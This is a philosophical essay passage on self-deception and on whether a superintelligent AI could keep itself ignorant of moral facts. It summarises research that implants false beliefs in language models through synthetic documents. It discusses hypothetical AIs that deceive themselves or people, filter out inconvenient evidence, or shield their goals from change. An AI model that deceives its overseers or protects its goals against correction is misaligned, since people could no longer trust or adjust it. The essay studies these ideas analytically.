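1. To know whether the calm is worth the risk, she has to know how well she really drives.
2. Once she knows, she would have to forget it, and then forget that she had forgotten.
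3. If she chooses without knowing, she is choosing blindly.

Yudkowsky adds that people can't believe things at will. Someone who tries to believe that the sky is green may at most come to believe that she believes it.

The third step is too strong, because a choice made without full knowledge needn't be blind. The driver could look up how often overconfident drivers crash and still not test her own skill. The woman at risk of Huntington's disease knew enough about dread and planning to decide against the test. The second step is more convincing, but it is a problem only for people who want a false belief, because someone who merely leaves a question open has nothing to forget.

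Yudkowsky later conceded part of the point in *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive*, a response to a reader who said he had deliberately chosen to believe in God. Yudkowsky admitted that when he wrote that nobody can believe the sky is green by an act of will, he was also trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. He hoped that people who thought they couldn't fool themselves would find it harder to do so. Because his original claim was partly meant to influence readers, it is weaker evidence about what people can do.

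The economist Robin Hanson objected that actions are deliberate to different degrees. He thought that even if nobody can deceive herself fully deliberately, there is still plenty of room for less deliberate self-deception. Yudkowsky replied that the distinction between deliberate and non-deliberate self-deception is worth drawing even if it is fuzzy, because anyone who wonders whether she is about to deceive herself deliberately is already doing it deliberately.

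Hanson's point is the best case for the other side, because people can change their beliefs indirectly. A woman who wants to believe in creation could move to the creationist's village, go to church every week and read only what her neighbours recommend. In twenty years she may well believe it, having chosen each step without ever deciding to believe.

A perfect reasoner couldn't expect to raise her confidence in a claim by choosing one-sided sources, because she would remember the choice and discount them accordingly. If she trusts her own learning, her expected future credence equals her present one whatever she chooses to read. The method works on people because they forget why they chose their sources, or never allow for it properly.

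Some beliefs make themselves true. A person who believes she keeps going when things get hard may keep going because she believes it. Yudkowsky accepts such beliefs, provided she can correctly expect the belief to become true once she holds it. In that case she isn't deceiving herself.

An AI might be able to deceive itself in ways that people can't. *On self-deception* describes a hypothetical superintelligence that can construct a false argument whose flaw is very hard to detect. It could use the argument on itself and then delete its memory of having written it, which would satisfy Yudkowsky's requirement of a second act of forgetting. But its later self would be just as clever and might find the flaw. It would also need some way to stop itself from looking, and an instruction not to look would suggest that there was something to find.

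### How one gap leads to others

An agent that avoids learning a fact directly may still infer it from other facts. A creationist who skips the chapter on evolution will still come across other evidence for it, such as bacteria that survive antibiotics, fossils that differ from one layer of rock to the next, and island birds that resemble those on the nearest mainland.

Suppose her credence in evolution is 5%, and that each of ten such findings is twice as likely if evolution is true as if it isn't. If the findings are independent apart from their link to evolution, and she reasons well, this is what happens:

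| Findings she has learned | Her credence in evolution |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 46% |
| 7 | 87% |
| 10 | 98% |

To stay near 5%, she would have to avoid or misread almost all of these findings. She will miss a good deal of biology if she avoids them, while misreading them will lead her to make mistakes about antibiotics and birds as well as about where species came from.

Yudkowsky explains how facts are entangled in this way in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, and applies the idea to creationism in *Dark Side Epistemology*. He says that to argue plausibly that someone designed human beings, a person would have to misdescribe the retina, the structure of the brain and the weak bonds in proteins. Most creationists instead misdescribe the theory of evolution, which connects these facts. To defend that, they misdescribe how science works, for instance by treating "theory"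 as another word for a guess. The error thus spreads from one fact to a general law, and then to the rules of reasoning.

In his opening example, Yudkowsky suggested that a geologist could tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble. A geologist replied that most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so nobody could tell the difference, though a mountain pebble would stand out. Yudkowsky added the correction in a footnote, as further proof that outsiders don't know which facts are connected. This makes it even harder for an agent to know where not to look, because it can't reliably avoid a subject without knowing what that subject is connected to.

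Still, many people live with such gaps. Some of the physicians whom Everhart and Hameed interviewed rejected evolution but considered it relevant to their work. People can do this partly because they can rely on others who know what they don't. A breeder can follow a vet's advice about antibiotics without asking why it works. An AI that had to do its own research in every field couldn't rely on others in this way.

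A gap is also safer than a false belief, because an agent with a gap can say that she doesn't know instead of giving a wrong answer. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, considers developers who want to stop an AI from replacing humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently. They might train it to believe that some group of humans is more valuable than any number of these beings, which Barrington assumes is false. If the AI can revise this belief, it may find evidence against it and drop it. If the developers make the AI almost certain of it, the belief will affect the AI's other beliefs. The AI might conclude that humans are so valuable because of their DNA, and it could then replace people with creatures that have human DNA but feel nothing.

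Barrington instead recommends giving the AI a strict rule against certain acts, since it could follow the rule while believing the truth about value. An AI that wanted to protect its own goal might prefer a similar method. The campaigner could put her money in a trust without having to believe anything false about the logger's town.

### Whether a general reasoner would find moral facts anyway

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that if there are moral facts, we should expect a superintelligence to work them out, just as we expect it to accept evolution. We can imagine a being that reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, and a few very clever creationists come close, but a superintelligence could reason about biology as well as about anything else. Being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximizer therefore tells us little about what a brilliant AI would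 be like.

The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who imagines a paperclip maximizer that masters human moral philosophy in order to deceive people but never uses it to question its own goal. He writes, "I acknowledge that this is possible. I deny that it's trivial." Although its argument might suggest more confidence, the essay gives moral realism about an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis about 50%.

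The comparison with evolution has an important weakness. Evolution left traces in bones and bacteria, so biologists keep finding evidence of it. Iron, by contrast, melts at the same temperature whether or not paperclips are worthless. If moral facts have no effect on physical things, as some realists believe, then ten findings in metallurgy would not change the AI's credence, and it could do excellent science without learning anything about ethics.

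Moral claims may still support one another. The essay follows Parfit in arguing that the line between oneself and others is arbitrary, so an agent that saw its own suffering as bad would come to see other people's suffering as bad. An AI with one moral belief could therefore acquire many more. A pure paperclip maximizer has no moral beliefs, but the essay suggests that it might experience pleasure and recognize that it is good, or work this out without feeling anything. An AI that feared its goal would change, however, would have a reason to avoid experiencing pleasure in the first place.

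Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays raises a similar issue. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) discusses Sharon Street's version, in which Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. This suggests that her preference is a flaw in her planning as well as an odd taste, and a good planner might notice the flaw without any moral insight. The paperclip maximizer doesn't have this problem, because its goal is the same every day.

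One commenter on the essay compares moral assumptions to Euclid's postulates. Mathematicians tried for centuries to prove his postulate about parallel lines from the others, before finding consistent geometries in which it is false. An intelligent being that started from different moral assumptions might likewise arrive at a consistent morality that most people would find appalling. A realist can answer that consistency isn't enough and that only one such system is true, but she has to explain how the AI would find out which one.

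The hopeful argument is strongest if an AI would have to cripple its general reasoning to stay ignorant of ethics, and much weaker if ethics is a separate subject that the AI can avoid learning about.

### Learning ethics by studying people

An AI that has to deal with people may find it hard to avoid learning about ethics. One version of this argument assumes that human behaviour depends on moral truths. An AI that wanted to turn the world into paperclips would have to predict how people would resist, so it would have to learn those truths. If learning them also motivated it to act morally, it would give up the plan. The argument doesn't apply if nobody would notice the AI's actions until it was too late, or if the AI is so powerful that resistance doesn't matter.

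A more basic reply is that the AI needs to know only what people believe is right. A historian can predict when a priest would have made a sacrifice without believing that the gods wanted one. Similarly, religious people in Kahan's survey could give the theory of evolution's answer without accepting the theory when the question began "according to the theory of evolution". An AI could add "according to human beings" to every moral claim it learned.

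What people believe can still be evidence of what is true. Suppose an AI has a 10% credence that suffering matters morally. If people would believe this 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, learning that they believe it raises the AI's credence only to about 11%. If the 80% were 30% instead, the AI's credence would rise to 25%.

The right numbers depend on why people have moral beliefs. Perhaps we would have evolved to condemn cruelty whatever the moral facts were, because groups that condemned it cooperated better. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* replies that we evolved a general ability to reason and then used it to discover moral facts. An AI would have to take a view on this dispute before it could judge how risky it was to study people.

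Railton's suggested link between moral and general learning concerns abilities rather than facts. If the two develop together, he writes, responsiveness to moral features might be "not easily removed without serious impairment" of an AI's other abilities. Developers who built a system without this responsiveness, or an AI that removed it from itself, would then end up with a less capable system. As Dung points out, Railton's suggestion allows exceptions, and an AI with moral understanding might still not act on it. So the link means that a paperclip maximizer would lose more of its abilities by keeping itself ignorant, but it doesn't make the maximizer's goal any less stable.

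### A filter that hides the evidence

A supporter of moral realism has suggested that training could make an AI avoid moral facts, so that the AI would not have to arrange this itself. If developers reward an AI for pursuing a goal that conflicts with what is right, training will select against versions that suddenly want to do good, but it will still favour intelligence. It might therefore produce a system in which a simpler part removes anything that points towards moral facts and a cleverer part works with what is left. He compares this to his own past habit of subconsciously avoiding facts about factory farms because he liked eating meat.

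This would solve the problem of knowing where not to look, because the clever part wouldn't need to know what it was missing or have a plan to stay ignorant. Training would keep whatever arrangement earned the most reward.

The proposer doubts that such a filter would keep working at high intelligence, and guesses that the limit is not far above the human level. He offers this only as an intuition, but there are reasons to agree with him. Suppose the filter catches 99% of 10,000 passages that contain moral evidence, so that 100 get through. If the passages are independent, and each is only 1.05 times as likely to appear if some moral claim is true as if it is false, together they would still raise a reader's credence in that claim from 5% to about 87%. A clever reader might also notice what was missing and wonder why.

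A cleverer filter could recognize moral arguments in unfamiliar forms, but only by understanding them. If that understanding would change the goals of any system that had it, it would change the filter's goals first. If the filter could understand the arguments without affecting the agent's goals, the agent would hardly need the filter.

On the other hand, a filter has to last only until the AI has made its paperclips. Greater intelligence might also strengthen the filter, since the people who score best on tests of careful reasoning are the most divided over climate change. They may be better at finding reasons to dismiss what they don't want to hear.

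### False facts in language models

Researchers have tested how well false beliefs hold up in language models. In a common method called synthetic document finetuning, they write thousands of articles, textbook pages and other texts that treat a false claim as true, then train a model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts in a large model, one at a time, and tested how deeply the model believed them.

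The researchers found that most kinds of implanted fact carried over to related tasks. For example, a model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F would be expected to use 450°F in code for a smart oven. A false law of gravity even affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

Many of the beliefs also survived challenge. When the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, it gave the false answer only slightly less often. Most beliefs persisted when a second model argued against them for four turns. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer thinking made almost no difference. When researchers instead put the claim in the model's instructions, the model often abandoned it when challenged.

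The method worked less well for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to think that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Slocum and colleagues also looked inside a smaller model for a pattern that separated implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. They found one for most of the falsehoods, but not for the most plausible ones. Finding the pattern doesn't prove that the model disbelieved those falsehoods, since it might reflect something else about the training texts.

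Implanting a false belief can affect unrelated beliefs. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training a small model on false facts shrank the gap between the probabilities it gave to simple truths and to simple falsehoods from 0.88 to an average of about 0.73. But the gap also fell to 0.75 after training on mathematics problems, so the false facts may not have caused the drop.

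Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found more striking damage. They trained models on documents that described invented companies and AI systems as real, and the models began to believe in other fictions too:

| One model's probability that each is real | Before training | After training the finished model | After adding changes learned by its earlier version |
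|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 1% | 55% | 25% |
| Tyrell Corporation, a company in a film | 3% | 53% | 18% |

In the last column, the researchers trained an earlier version of the model, from before its developers had taught it to act as an assistant, and added the resulting changes to the finished model. The finished model believed the intended claims about as strongly but was much less confused about fiction. So some of the damage comes from how researchers implant a belief, not just from how facts depend on one another. Barrington's argument would lead us to expect errors about closely related matters, but the invented companies gave the model no reason to believe in Harry Potter.

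In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) describe the closest thing yet to believing on demand. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a statement of its fact in a marked place. Afterwards, they could put a new false claim in that place and the model would often treat it as its own knowledge. On simple questions, it did so 9% of the time before training and 86% after training on 10,000 facts. These beliefs were weaker under pushback than ones implanted individually. An AI that controlled its own instructions might use such a method on itself, though it could still read the claim in those instructions.

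*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained in this way may be playing a role rather than believing the claim. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* similarly warns that models may recognize fabricated documents and learn from them differently. If so, a more capable model might be harder to fool and might also realize that someone had tried to fool it.

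Slocum and colleagues didn't test moral beliefs, so their results may not fully carry over. But they suggest that some moral falsehoods would be easier to implant than others. "Suffering doesn't matter" contradicts so much human writing that it might be as fragile as the false law of gravity. "There are no moral facts" is a respectable view among philosophers, so a model might accept it much more readily. If moral realism is true, this belief could keep an AI from looking for moral facts without seeming strange to anyone, including the AI.

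### A system that has already read the books

Today's language models can't protect themselves by avoiding moral philosophy. Their developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including scripture, novels, legal judgments and works of ethics, and only later train them to behave as assistants and pursue particular aims. By the time a model has an aim that could give it a reason to avoid moral writing, it has already absorbed that writing.

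Even an AI that has read everything could keep itself ignorant by not thinking some arguments through. It might know from biology how hens respond to injury, and from philosophy why many people think pain matters wherever it occurs, yet never put the two together. But it would have to know which ideas to keep apart. It would also have to avoid the subject with its users, who can ask about hens at any time.

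An agent might instead try to have the knowledge removed. Sutradhar and Roger mention that researchers have used synthetic documents to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods. That would leave the agent with false beliefs rather than ignorance, with the risks that Barrington describes and perhaps some of the confusion that Nutter and colleagues found.

Petersen's argument suggests that the system may not want to do any of this. Even "make paperclips" is too vague to guide a superintelligence, because it doesn't settle whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. Since programmers can't answer every such question in advance, the AI has to learn much of its goal. This raises a puzzle that Petersen traces to David Hume. Any change to the AI's final goal is arbitrary unless the AI has a standard for improving it, but then that standard seems to be its real final goal.

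His answer is that the AI can look for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants, settling its beliefs and its goal together. Such a system would work out what it is trying to do partly from moral writing. Suppose training has left an AI with only a rough aim of being helpful. It has to decide whether helping a farmer includes telling him that his hens are suffering, and ignoring ethics would make that decision harder.

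Petersen concludes that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allows. He accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, and cites Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. A language model could also end up with a narrow and definite goal, if its later training rewarded one strongly enough. It would then have the paperclip maximizer's reason to avoid moral facts, but it would already have learned a vast number of moral arguments. It could treat them as information about what people say and keep pursuing its goal. Its indifference to ethics would then protect that goal, however much it knew about the subject.
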